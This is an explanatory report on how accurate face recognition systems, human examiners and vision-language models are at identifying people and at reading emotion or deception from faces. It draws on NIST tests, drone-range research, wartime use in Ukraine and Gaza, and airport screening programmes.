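*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested people and four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 on the same 20 pairs of photographs, chosen to be very difficult. Participants rated how likely each pair was to show the same person on a seven-point scale. According to NIST, the 184 participants included 87 professional face examiners, 13 "super-recognisers" with exceptional natural ability, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students.

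The face examiners and super-recognisers did better than the fingerprint examiners and students, although individual scores varied widely. All four algorithms performed within the human range, and the newest scored above the median face examiner. Jonathon Phillips of NIST said at the time that an algorithm from three years earlier would have done about as well as an average student.

The team then combined judgements by averaging the ratings. Two examiners together were more accurate than one, but one examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners. Averaging helps most when the two judges make different mistakes, because one judge's correct rating then has a fair chance of offsetting the other's error. Two examiners with similar training are more likely to misjudge the same pair of faces than an examiner and an algorithm are.

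This result supports having a person and a program judge a pair of faces separately and then combining their answers. Police and armies usually have the program search a gallery first and a person review the candidates it returns, so the reviewer already knows the program's answer. The comparison is also unusually hard, because the candidates are the closest lookalikes among thousands or millions of people.

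Face examiners also need time, because they compare ears, scars and noses one by one. In a study published in 2015, they did no better than students when they saw a pair of faces for two seconds, but better when they had thirty. Super-recognisers were accurate even at two seconds, but in another test many of their errors were confident judgements that two different people were the same person. Before an attack, that error is more dangerous than failing to recognise that two faces match.

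### Recent error rates

The algorithms in that study are now outdated. Grother and colleagues tracked Rank One Computing's software in NIST's one-to-many tests, which used a gallery of 1.6 million people and a threshold that allowed false positives in 1 percent of searches. The software missed 31 percent of enrolled people in 2018 and less than 0.3 percent in 2023. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15 percent for a leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. That rate is comparable with Rank One's 2023 result only if the galleries and false positive settings were the same.

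Progress on police mugshots may be approaching a limit. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, found that one-to-one accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed in three years. Klare, who works for ROC (formerly Rank One), suggested that some of the remaining apparent errors could be identical twins or mistakes in the human labels. Searches of large galleries were still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had placed first in most of NIST's one-to-many tests, including a search of 12 million people, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The announcement does not give the error rates.

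An untrained person who gets a third of the Kent pairs wrong clearly performs much worse than this. But Grother says that a face search will succeed "100% of the time" provided that the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality problems are limited. He lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injury as the main remaining causes of error. Several of these are common in war, and many of the people an army wants to identify have never been in its database.

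### Masks, ageing, pose and skin tone

Face recognition has become much more tolerant of changes in appearance, but how tolerant depends on the change.

Masks hide the mouth, nose and jaw. When NIST added digital masks to photographs in July 2020, the best existing algorithms failed to match about 5 percent of people, compared with 0.3 percent without masks. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed 20 to 50 percent of the time. Developers then trained new versions on masked faces and recovered part of the lost accuracy. A surgical mask leaves the eyes and forehead visible, so these results are little guide to how well algorithms would match a face covered by a scarf and sunglasses.

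Ageing affects face recognition most when people were first photographed young. Grother and colleagues report the best results for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. For photographs taken ten years apart, they highlight miss rates of 15.5 percent for females and 22.3 percent for males, apparently among people first photographed as teenagers. These rates are for an early 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that Ukraine has relied on during the war. An army searching for a 24-year-old fighter may have only a school photograph or identity card from when he was 14.

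Face recognition software used to fail when the head was turned away from the camera, but now it often succeeds. Klare reports that several algorithms, given a profile view, put the right person first in a gallery of 1.6 million about 95 percent of the time, although these were police photographs with good lighting. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people and searched for it with later pictures. Algorithms found him in sunglasses, in deep shadow and turned 90 degrees from the camera, but missed him in some other pictures. In one of the hardest, only one algorithm found him, and it ranked him fifteenth. The demonstration used only one man's face, but it gives an idea of what now works. Grother also found that turning the head increases false matches as well as misses.

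Skin tone affects misses (false non-matches) mainly through the quality of the photograph, because a badly exposed picture of a dark-skinned person can lose detail that the algorithm needs. Grother and colleagues found that one competitive American algorithm had false non-match rates from 0.16 to 0.54 percent, depending on the person's country of birth. Better photography can reduce that gap, but it would not remove the larger differences in false matches between Polish, Iraqi and Ghanaian men, because those come from how the algorithm tells faces apart.

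NIST's tests on video of people who were not posing give a better idea of how well face recognition works in surveillance. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithm of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same recordings, holding the number of false positives fixed for each one.

| Recording | People in gallery | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
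|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | under 0.5% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | under 0.5% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

Television journalism was the hardest, although it had one of the smallest galleries. People in the footage often had their heads turned well away from the camera, and the enrolled photographs were also taken in uncontrolled conditions. An army that builds its wanted list from social media and propaganda videos has much the same problem with both the images on its list and the images it compares with them.

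### Small and distant faces

The usual measure of detail in a face image is the inter-pupillary distance (IPD), the number of pixels between the pupils. Merino and colleagues cite forensic guidance that face recognition systems typically work better with an IPD of 64 to 128 pixels. An adult's pupils are about 63 millimetres apart, so at an IPD of 64 pixels, each pixel covers about a millimetre. Each pixel from the Gorgon Stare cameras covers 15 centimetres, so both eyes would fit inside one pixel. The image would also mostly show the top of the head.

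Human reviewers are no safeguard at low resolution. Merino's team asked 100 people to compare sharp police photographs with low-resolution versions, in 320 pairs chosen for their difficulty. When the pupils were 10 pixels apart, participants were right 50.7 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, yet their average confidence was 77 percent. At 5 pixels they were right 35.9 percent of the time and still 70.7 percent confident. Easier pairs would have produced better scores, but a search program returns difficult ones. A reviewer's stated confidence about a blurred face may therefore be of very little use to a commander.

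Software can also match a poor image to the wrong person. In one of Grother's examples, a face image of 32 by 24 pixels scored highly against a photograph of somebody else. An operator might expect a bad image to produce no match, and so take a match as a sign that the image was good enough.

The most relevant tests for drones come from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. Its cameras film people from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones up to 400 metres high, often through turbulence, in which warm air bends and blurs a distant image. NIST's long-range test used cooperative subjects and a gallery of 48,000. In that test, Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence but became much worse from 650 metres.

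*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a leading system from the programme. FarSight tracks a person through the video, corrects some of the blur, and compares the face, body shape and gait (way of walking). It then combines the three scores, giving more weight to whichever feature is clearest. In one test of face recognition alone, with the threshold set for a 1 percent false positive identification rate (FPIR), it missed 49.9 percent of enrolled people. The paper also evaluates FarSight on a newer and larger version of the test.

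| Evidence used | Right person among the top 20 candidates | Enrolled people missed at 1% FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Gait | 93.2% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| All three | 95.5% | 44.9% |

All of these videos showed the face from long range or an elevated position, though the whole head might be only 20 pixels high. When the face was hidden or unusable, the full system missed 69.3 percent.

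The two columns look contradictory because they measure different tasks. In the first, the tester knows that the person is in the gallery, and the system succeeds if it puts the right name anywhere in a list of 20. In the second, the person might be a stranger. The system must be confident enough to name one person if they are enrolled, but must almost never name anyone if they are not. FarSight is good at the first task and poor at the second. An intelligence team with reason to think one of several hundred known men is in a compound could use the list of 20 to decide whom to investigate, but a drone flying over a town has to do the second task.

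In NIST's independent test, whose gallery included better enrolment photographs, FarSight had a miss rate of 32 percent at the same false positive identification rate (FPIR). Two commercial systems had miss rates of 53 and 66 percent. The miss rate of about one half therefore depends heavily on the stored photographs as well as on the distance.

The galleries were also small. The two in the newer BRIAR test each held about 880 people, including distractors. If FarSight follows the usual formula, a 1 percent FPIR in a gallery of that size implies a false match rate of about one in 88,000. At the same threshold, about 11 percent of searches of a 10,000-person gallery would return a false match, and a search of a million-person gallery would return about eleven on average.

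Sharpening an image can make a face look clearer without making it easier to identify. In *Restore What Matters*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran BRIAR video distorted by atmospheric turbulence through a restoration network before matching the faces. One-to-one accuracy rose slightly, from 62.6 to 63.5 percent, but the miss rate in searches also rose, from 51.2 to 51.6 percent. In one case a face became visibly clearer while its similarity to the correct person fell. A restoration network fills in missing detail from what faces usually look like, so it may replace the person's distinctive features. An analyst who sees only the sharpened image cannot tell which details the camera recorded. Training the restoration and recognition networks together helped, but the miss rate was still 49.9 percent.

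Discarding bad frames has worked better. Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *TransFIRA+*, trained a second network to predict which frames the recognition network would attribute to the right person. They dropped the rest and gave the most recognisable frames more weight. With the threshold set for one false match per million comparisons, this raised the share of genuine BRIAR pairs accepted from 8.5 to 59.8 percent for a model trained on web photographs, and from 75.0 to 88.9 percent for a model trained on BRIAR's own footage. These are one-to-one results on an older version of the BRIAR test, so they cannot be compared with FarSight's miss rates.

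Before any filtering, the model trained on the right kind of footage scored 75 percent and the other 8.5 percent, a gap as important as the improvement from filtering. A product that performs very well on passport photographs may therefore be nearly useless on drone footage. Filtering also sometimes leaves no usable frame, though for a targeting decision having no answer is often better than having a wrong one. When Tu's team applied filtering to images of bodies in security video, the share of true matches that the system could score at all fell from 77 to 71 percent in one collection, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

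### Face recognition in Ukraine and Gaza

Ukraine's defence ministry began using Clearview AI in March 2022, a few weeks after the Russian invasion, as Reuters reported at the time. Clearview had collected more than ten billion photographs from the web, over two billion of them from the Russian social network VKontakte. It offered the service free, to check people at checkpoints, identify the dead and reunite families. By November 2023, according to Time magazine, more than 1,500 Ukrainian officials had used it to identify over 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials who had taken part in the invasion.

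That total counts the identifications officials made, whether or not they were correct. Only some would have been easy to confirm, for example because a social media profile showed the same tattoo or named the dead man's regiment. The company said that its software worked on the dead even when the face was damaged, but Reuters cited research for the US Department of Energy that found decomposition made facial recognition less effective. Ukrainian volunteers also used matches to contact the families of dead Russian soldiers, according to The Washington Post. A false match could lead them to tell a mother that her living son was dead, and at a checkpoint it could lead soldiers to detain or even kill a civilian.

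Better evidence of errors comes from Gaza. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli military intelligence was running a large face recognition programme there, using Google Photos and software from the Israeli company Corsight. Intelligence officers told the newspaper that the programme began as a search for hostages taken on 7 October 2023 and grew into a search for anyone with ties to Hamas. They said Corsight's software worked poorly on grainy footage and obscured faces, and that the system had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. The officers gave no count of these errors, so nobody outside the programme can calculate an error rate.

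The poet Mosab Abu Toha was one of the people an Israeli facial recognition program picked out in Gaza. In November 2023 he was walking south with his wife and three children when soldiers at a checkpoint called him out of the crowd. They held him for two days, and he says they beat him. Israeli officials told the New York Times that cameras had scanned his face and a program had then found him on a list of wanted people. Abu Toha says he has no connection to Hamas. The Israeli military said at the time that it had questioned several civilians because of intelligence about contacts with militant groups, and released them afterwards.

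The Times presented this as a misidentification. The software may have confused his face with another man's, but it may also have recognised him correctly, with the mistake being in the list. The officials' account fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, and in that case he would have been stopped even with a perfect algorithm. NIST's tests measure only the first kind of error, because the testers know who is in every photograph and do not have to decide who belongs on a list.

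Even a correct match to an accurate list shows only who a man is and what somebody believed about him when they added his name. Under the American rules, that may be enough to justify attacking him if he belongs to a force declared hostile. Otherwise, soldiers have to judge what he is doing now. Even if face recognition correctly identified the man digging beside the road at night, the crew would still not know whether he was burying a bomb or clearing a ditch.

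## Reading emotion and deception from faces and demeanour

Soldiers at a checkpoint have a few seconds to judge strangers, and they judge partly by whether a person looks angry, frightened, calm or shifty. Security agencies have trained officers to read such signs, and companies sell software for the same purpose. People and software can both describe facial movements fairly well, but they are much less reliable at judging what the person feels. People who try to spot liars by watching them do little better than chance.

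People easily confuse a facial movement, the emotion an observer sees in it and the emotion the person feels. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that psychologists have often mixed up questions about the three by treating the face as a direct readout of experience. If a driver at a checkpoint lowers his eyebrows, every soldier there might agree that he looks angry when he is only squinting into the sun.

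### How often anger produces a scowl

The idea that each emotion has its own facial expression goes back at least to Charles Darwin, and the American psychologist Paul Ekman built a research programme on it in the 1960s. According to his basic-emotion view, anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a typical expression, which evolved as a signal and which people everywhere recognise. For anger it is a scowl, with lowered brows, a hard stare and tight lips. Supporters accept that expressions vary, because people hide their feelings or follow local customs about showing them, but they hold that each emotion has a core pattern.

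In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined whether the evidence linking facial expressions to emotions is strong enough to support how courts, security agencies and technology companies use it. They applied four tests. To reveal anger, a scowl would have to appear most of the time when people are angry (reliability) and rarely when they are not (specificity). Both results would have to hold in other studies and populations (generality), and researchers would need independent proof that the people were angry (validity). Following an earlier convention, they treated a rate of 70 to 90 percent as strong support, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak.

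The evidence that people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion was weak. An analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, and in 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the review, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. She added that they may also cry, smile or widen their eyes and gasp. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives 35 percent for scowling, but that figure includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl. The rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers define the expression. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*,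 found the complete expected expression in 13 percent of cases across the six emotions, and a complete or partial one in 23 percent.

Researchers know even less about specificity, because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion. The best-studied example is the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Many people take it as proof of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners made this smile in one study and 25 of 119 in the other, and whether fighters were interacting with an audience predicted it better than how happy they said they were.

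To judge from a scowl whether a driver is angry, a soldier needs to know how often angry drivers scowl and how often other drivers do. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drivers are angry. If a quarter of the angry drivers scowl, and 5 percent of the others do too because of the sun or the traffic, then 25 angry drivers and 45 others will scowl. A scowling driver then has a 36 percent chance of being angry, compared with 10 percent for drivers in general. The scowl is a useful clue, but most scowling drivers are not angry, and a soldier who relied on scowls would miss three-quarters of the angry ones. The 5 percent is a guess, and a higher figure would make the clue weaker.

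Validity is the hardest test to meet, because experimenters mostly have to rely on what people say they felt. Physical measures such as sweating don't solve this problem, since sweating can increase, decrease or stay the same when people are angry. The reliance on self-reports weakens the evidence both for and against a link between faces and emotions. For example, if some participants reported anger but felt hardly any, the true link between anger and scowling is stronger than the one measured in the studies.

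### How basic-emotion researchers reply

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (Witkower, Rule and Tracy, 2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Durán and Fernández-Dols had also found an average correlation of 0.30 between the strength of an emotion and the strength of the expected expression. Witkower and colleagues point out that this correlation is larger than 76 percent of the combined results previously reported in personality and social psychology. They add that it would have been larger if the analysis had included studies of amusement and studies that compare the same person at different moments.

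Both sides can be right. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and faces are connected, but it also means that one accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the other, which leaves a lot of room for error in judging any one driver.

Other supporters of the theory, such as the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, have revised it. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, they concede that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and argue that people also signal emotion with the voice, gaze, head, body and touch. They want researchers to study expressions as they unfold, since most experiments have used still photographs.

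Large new studies offer some support for this richer version. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 short videos, mainly from North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers found 21 dimensions in the emotions people reported, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes how different statistical methods lead to very different counts, and cites an objection that this group's method favours the categories the researchers started with.

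The finding that individual differences were "massive" matters more to a soldier than the number of dimensions. A wife may know that her husband goes quiet when he is furious, but a stranger who sees him once through a car window doesn't know his usual expressions.

### Faces from other cultures

The classic evidence that facial expressions are universal comes from Papua New Guinea. Ekman asked members of the Fore, a people with little outside contact, to show how their faces would look in various situations, such as after a child's death. He showed videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotions. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes the students as highly accurate, but Barrett and colleagues give accuracy figures that vary widely.

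| Emotion the Fore participant was asked to show | American students who chose it |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 73% |
| Sadness | 68% |
| Anger | 51% |
| Disgust | 46% |
| Surprise | 27% |
| Fear | 18% |

The students were no better at recognising fear than if they had guessed, which would give about 17 percent. Fear is probably the emotion that soldiers see most often at a checkpoint.

Choosing from a short list also helps observers give the expected answer, because they can eliminate the other options and cannot answer "confused" or "hungry" unless the list includes it. Agreement falls when researchers let people use their own words. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania called scowling faces angry 65 percent of the time, but often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently saw the wide-eyed, gasping face, which Ekman's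 followers call fear, as a threat to attack.

Differences in how people read facial expressions are smaller between societies that share more media and trade. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* identified 28 dimensions of facial expression and found that 21 of them, including anger and fear, had very similar meanings in six countries. But *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports that people in East Asia often recognise the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust less well than people in the West. In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined 87 studies and found that people were about nine percentage points more accurate at reading emotion in faces from their own national or ethnic group.

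In nearly all of these experiments, observers were counted as "accurate" if they chose the emotion that someone had posed. Foreign troops looking at a frightened farmer have a harder task, because he is not trying to make his fear easy to recognise.

### The same face in a different scene

People rarely see a face on its own. Adults shown only a face, in a standard posed photograph, choose the expected emotion about 80 percent of the time, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. In 2008 the psychologist Hillel Aviezer and his colleagues pasted photographs of faces onto bodies in different scenes. Most observers called a standard disgusted face angry when it appeared in an angry scene. The scene could also change whether a face seemed to express a pleasant or an unpleasant feeling.

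A scene has limited influence on how people read a face. According to *Asymmetries of Influence*, Aviezer's effect was strongest with angry scenes, weaker with sad ones and weakest with fearful ones, which matches how closely each emotion's typical face resembles disgust. The same paper tested sad, angry and fearful faces with body postures alone and did not find this pattern, so it may not hold for every expression.

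A written description of a scene also changes the emotion people see in a face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used 604 photographs of well-known actors, each playing a part in a short written scenario, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. According to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, one group of volunteers rated the emotion in the scenarios alone, another rated the faces alone, and a third rated each face together with its scenario. The third group's ratings depended mainly on the scenarios. The actors also made many different expressions for the same emotion.

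Context also carries information, and ignoring it would often make people worse judges. In 2012 Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. The score was on record, so the answers could be checked. People who saw only the faces could not tell winners from losers, while people who saw the bodies, with or without the faces, could. When the team put losers' faces on winners' bodies, observers based their judgements on the body but thought they were reading the face.

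So people judge better when the context is true and worse when it is false, and the face gives them little help in telling which it is. They also cannot easily ignore the context. In another of Aviezer's experiments, the body influenced participants even when he told them to ignore it. *A hierarchical model of social perception* offers evidence that the brain combines face and body at a late stage. If so, the angry body leaves the early image of the face intact and changes the conclusion people draw from it.

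In military work, much of the context comes from other people. A soldier may hear over the radio that insurgents are using white cars, then see a white car whose driver has a tense face. If the warning makes the face look hostile, and he treats that hostility as a second reason for suspicion, he has counted the warning twice. The error is hard to catch afterwards because he will honestly report that the driver looked hostile.

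### How machines read expressions

Software can start by identifying only the movements of the face. The Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, numbers each visible movement without assigning it a meaning. Number 4 is a lowered brow and 12 is a raised corner of the lips. People need weeks of training to use the system and then have to code video frame by frame, so researchers have trained neural networks to do it.

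Barrett and colleagues report that these programs agreed with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 competition on everyday images, accuracy was below 83 percent. A stricter score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.65. This score is more informative because most movements are absent from most faces, which inflates plain accuracy. Newer programs are probably better, but even a perfect one would only detect that the driver's brows are lowered, without explaining why.

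To build an emotion classifier, developers collect faces that people have labelled "angry", "afraid" and so on, and train a network to predict the label for a new face. The network learns to disregard who the person is and respond to expression, which a face recognition network learns to disregard. But its labels record the emotions that observers saw or actors posed, so at best it can reproduce those labels. Barrett told Northeastern University that companies that claim to detect anger have algorithms that can probably detect scowling.

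Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI models that take images and text and answer in text. They do not need special training to answer questions about emotion. A user can show one a photograph and ask how the person feels, and it answers from what it has learned from huge numbers of images and captions. In principle it could also use the scene around the person, as people do.

### Eleven models and 2,500 generated faces

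Until recently, published results suggested that VLMs were very bad at reading emotion from faces. Four psychology experts rated each of the 2,500 computer-generated portraits in the EmoNet-Face-HQ test for 40 emotions, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7 (as strong as possible). The paper introducing the test reported that VLMs were on average no better than random guessing.

In October 2026, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues showed in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* that much of this failure came from the benchmark's prompts. One prompt told the model to list exactly 25 emotions for each face, so a model that detected only three had to add 22 others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001, which is chance level, with that prompt and 0.432 on the same pictures with another of the benchmark's prompts.

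Hallmen's team tested eleven smaller models that anyone can download. They asked one question at a time, such as "Does this face express anger?", and recorded the probability each model gave to the answer "yes". They converted these probabilities to the experts' scale and compared them with each expert's ratings. The main results cover the five emotions on which the experts agreed most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude.

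The score is a form of Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. For each picture one takes the difference between the two ratings and squares it, so that a 4 against a 5 costs 1 point and a 0 against a 7 costs 49. If *D* is the average cost and *C* is the average cost when the ratings are paired at random, then

kappa = 1 − *D*/*C*

On this measure, perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Two experts scored 0.468 with each other, so there was a little over half as much disagreement between them as random pairing would produce. The score is not the percentage of pictures they agreed on.

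| Who was compared | Average agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.468 |
| Eleven VLMs with one expert, from written answers | 0.425 |
| Eleven VLMs with one expert, from the probability of "yes" | 0.553 |

All eleven models agreed more closely with an individual expert than a second expert did, partly because one person's ratings contain personal quirks, which averaging removes. When the team averaged three experts' ratings and compared them with the fourth's, agreement rose to 0.563. The models' mean agreement, measured the same way, was 0.543, and only one model was clearly better than the three experts' average.

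The models' lead also depends on the conversion to the experts' scale, which the team fitted on half of the pictures and applied to the other half. Without the conversion, the models averaged 0.415, and only two were clearly ahead of a second expert. Somebody who used such a model on drivers' faces would therefore first need expert ratings of similar faces. Anger, the emotion that matters most at a checkpoint, was the weakest of the five, with the models averaging 0.458, slightly below the experts' 0.468. Across all 40 emotions, the experts reached only 0.202.

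These results don't measure whether anyone can tell what a person feels, because the faces are synthetic. The experts recorded what the portraits seemed to express, and the models predicted those judgements. If the experts share a mistaken belief, such as that a scowl means anger, a model that reproduces their error will still score well. Hallmen and colleagues also distinguish between predicting experts' judgements and knowing what someone feels. They ran a further test on 2,052 photographs of real people, where asking for probabilities improved accuracy by only three percentage points. Those people were posing, so their expressions may not have matched their feelings.

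### Video, and what viewers feel

Vision language models (VLMs) make poor use of the way emotions unfold over time. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on two collections of video clips and compared them with networks built only to recognise emotions. They then shuffled the frames of each clip. One collection had 100 clips for each of seven emotions, so random guessing would be right 14 percent of the time.

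| Model | Correct, frames in order | Correct, frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| HiCMAE (specialist) | 62% | 53% |
| MAE-DFER (specialist) | 61% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (VLM) | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL (VLM) | 58% | 59% |

The specialist networks got worse when the order of the frames was lost, while the VLMs barely changed. The VLMs seem to treat a video as separate photographs and so to miss the difference between a smile that fades and one that grows. Using more frames did not solve this. The two VLMs the team tested improved up to about five frames per second and then got worse.

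Gemini did slightly better than both specialists in this test, although Agarwal's team describe VLMs as struggling to outperform them. The gap was clearer on the other collection, which has eleven emotions. There, the better specialist was right 44 percent of the time and Gemini 39 percent. VLMs also tended to mistake rare emotions for common ones, such as disappointment for sadness, and rarely did the reverse. An army that used a VLM to look for an unusual state of mind would probably get a more common one instead. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's may handle video better.

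*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on what emotion pictures of people, animals, objects and landscapes would produce in a viewer. The best models scored roughly 70 to 85 percent when choosing among six emotions, and newer versions from Google and OpenAI beat their predecessors. The models did worst on anger and surprise, though one of the picture collections had only seven anger pictures and another had 22. Telling two models the age, sex, country and mood of each person who had rated a picture hardly improved their predictions of that person's ratings.

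That is a weakness in using one kind of context, but predicting how a picture will make a viewer feel differs from judging a person in it. For example, a photograph of a smiling soldier beside a body may disgust viewers. The relevant experiment would show a model the same face in different true and false scenes, as Aviezer did with people, and check its answers against a known fact, such as a tennis score.

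### Judging lies from demeanour

A checkpoint guard usually cares more about whether a driver is lying than whether he is afraid. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others they watched or listened to were telling the truth. The participants were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They recognised 61 percent of true statements and 47 percent of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Police officers and other professionals did no better than everyone else.

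At those rates, if half the statements are lies, a judge who calls someone a liar is right about 55 percent of the time. Liars are much rarer among travellers, so nearly all such accusations against travellers would be wrong.

People are bad at detecting lies mainly because they rely on poor signs. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they could tell that someone was lying, nearly two thirds said that liars avoid eye contact. DePaulo and her colleagues had already combined the studies that measured eye contact and found practically no difference between liars and people telling the truth. Most of the other signs they examined had weak links to lying or none.

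Ekman argued that "micro-expressions", which last a fraction of a second, reveal emotions that people are trying to hide. In 2008, Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke found them in only about 2 percent of the expressions they analysed, and in genuine expressions as well as faked ones. An officer who relied on them to detect lies would miss most liars and suspect some honest people.

Bond and DePaulo found that people who badly want to be believed look more deceptive whether or not they are lying. Defenders of demeanour evidence fairly object that most laboratory lies are trivial, and that a person with a bomb in his car has far more to hide than a student lying about a film. But an innocent driver facing a rifle also has a lot at stake, and his fear of being disbelieved can be mistaken for guilt. Ekman himself called this mistake the "Othello error", after the character who kills his innocent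 wife.

Asking questions detects deception better than watching for suspicious signs. In a trial published in 2015, Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando compared the two methods at international airports, using mock passengers with false stories. Security agents who looked for suspicious signs caught about 3 percent of the mock passengers. Agents who had friendly conversations and asked unexpected questions about things the passenger ought to know caught about 66 percent. For example, somebody who claims to work in a town should know how he gets to work. The method requires a common language, a few minutes of safe conversation and some knowledge of the place, and soldiers at a foreign roadblock may have none of these.

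### Screening at airports and borders

The largest attempt to detect dangerous people by their demeanour was Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, a programme that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) expanded from 2007. Officers watched airport security queues and gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Those with enough points received extra questioning and searches, and some were referred to the police. A checklist that The Intercept published in 2015 included exaggerated yawning, whistling and a "cold penetrating stare". Barrett and colleagues report that the TSA and the FBI trained agents to detect emotions and intentions using the standard facial expressions of the basic-emotion view.

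The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2010 that the TSA had deployed the programme across the country before establishing that it had a scientific basis. Between 2004 and 2008, officers sent about 152,000 passengers for extra screening, which led to about 1,100 arrests, mostly over immigration status, outstanding warrants and false documents. The GAO also found that 16 people later linked to terrorist plots passed through airports with the programme at least 23 times. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because nobody knows whether officers had a chance to observe these people, and a plotter on an ordinary journey may have nothing to be nervous about.

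The best evidence for the programme was a 2011 study by the Department of Homeland Security, which concluded that officers were about nine times as likely as random selection to pick out "high-risk" passengers. But the study counted passengers as high-risk if they carried false documents or banned items, or were arrested, which does not make someone a terrorist. The GAO also found flaws in the study's design and data. In 2013, after the TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme, the GAO recommended that the agency limit further funding. It also found that some officers referred passengers far more often than others, which suggests that whether a passenger was referred depended partly on who was on duty.

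The TSA shortened its list to 36 signs and gathered research to support them. In 2017 the GAO found valid evidence for only eight of them, and judged that 98 percent of the TSA's sources did not support the signs they were cited for. By then the TSA was moving its specialist officers back into ordinary screening work.

Several groups have tried to automate lie detection. The best-known project in Europe, iBorderCtrl, ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million from the European Union. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam, and software looked for signs of lying in small facial movements. In an early test with 32 volunteers, some of whom were told to lie, the software correctly classified about three quarters of both the truths and the lies.

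That is much better than 54 percent, but 32 people is a very small sample, and people who lie on instruction have nothing to fear. At that accuracy, the system would also fail about one honest traveller in four. In 2019 a journalist from The Intercept tried it at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered 16 questions truthfully. The system judged four of the answers to be lies. That is close to the error rate implied by the developers' own figures, though one person's test cannot establish the rate.

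The University of Arizona's AVATAR kiosk combined video of the face and eyes with analysis of the voice. Aaron Elkins, one of its developers, said in 2018 that it was 60 to 75 percent accurate, and sometimes 80 percent. A tool like this could help officials decide whose luggage to open, if someone measured its errors on real travellers. Measuring them is difficult because officials rarely find out whether the travellers they let through were lying.

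### At a checkpoint and from a drone

Most of the people in these experiments had their faces in full view. A driver at a checkpoint may have a scarf over his mouth and be behind a dirty windscreen at dusk, with headlights shining in the soldiers' eyes. He is also likely to be afraid, whatever he intends, so soldiers who treat fear as a warning sign will wrongly suspect people who are only afraid of them.

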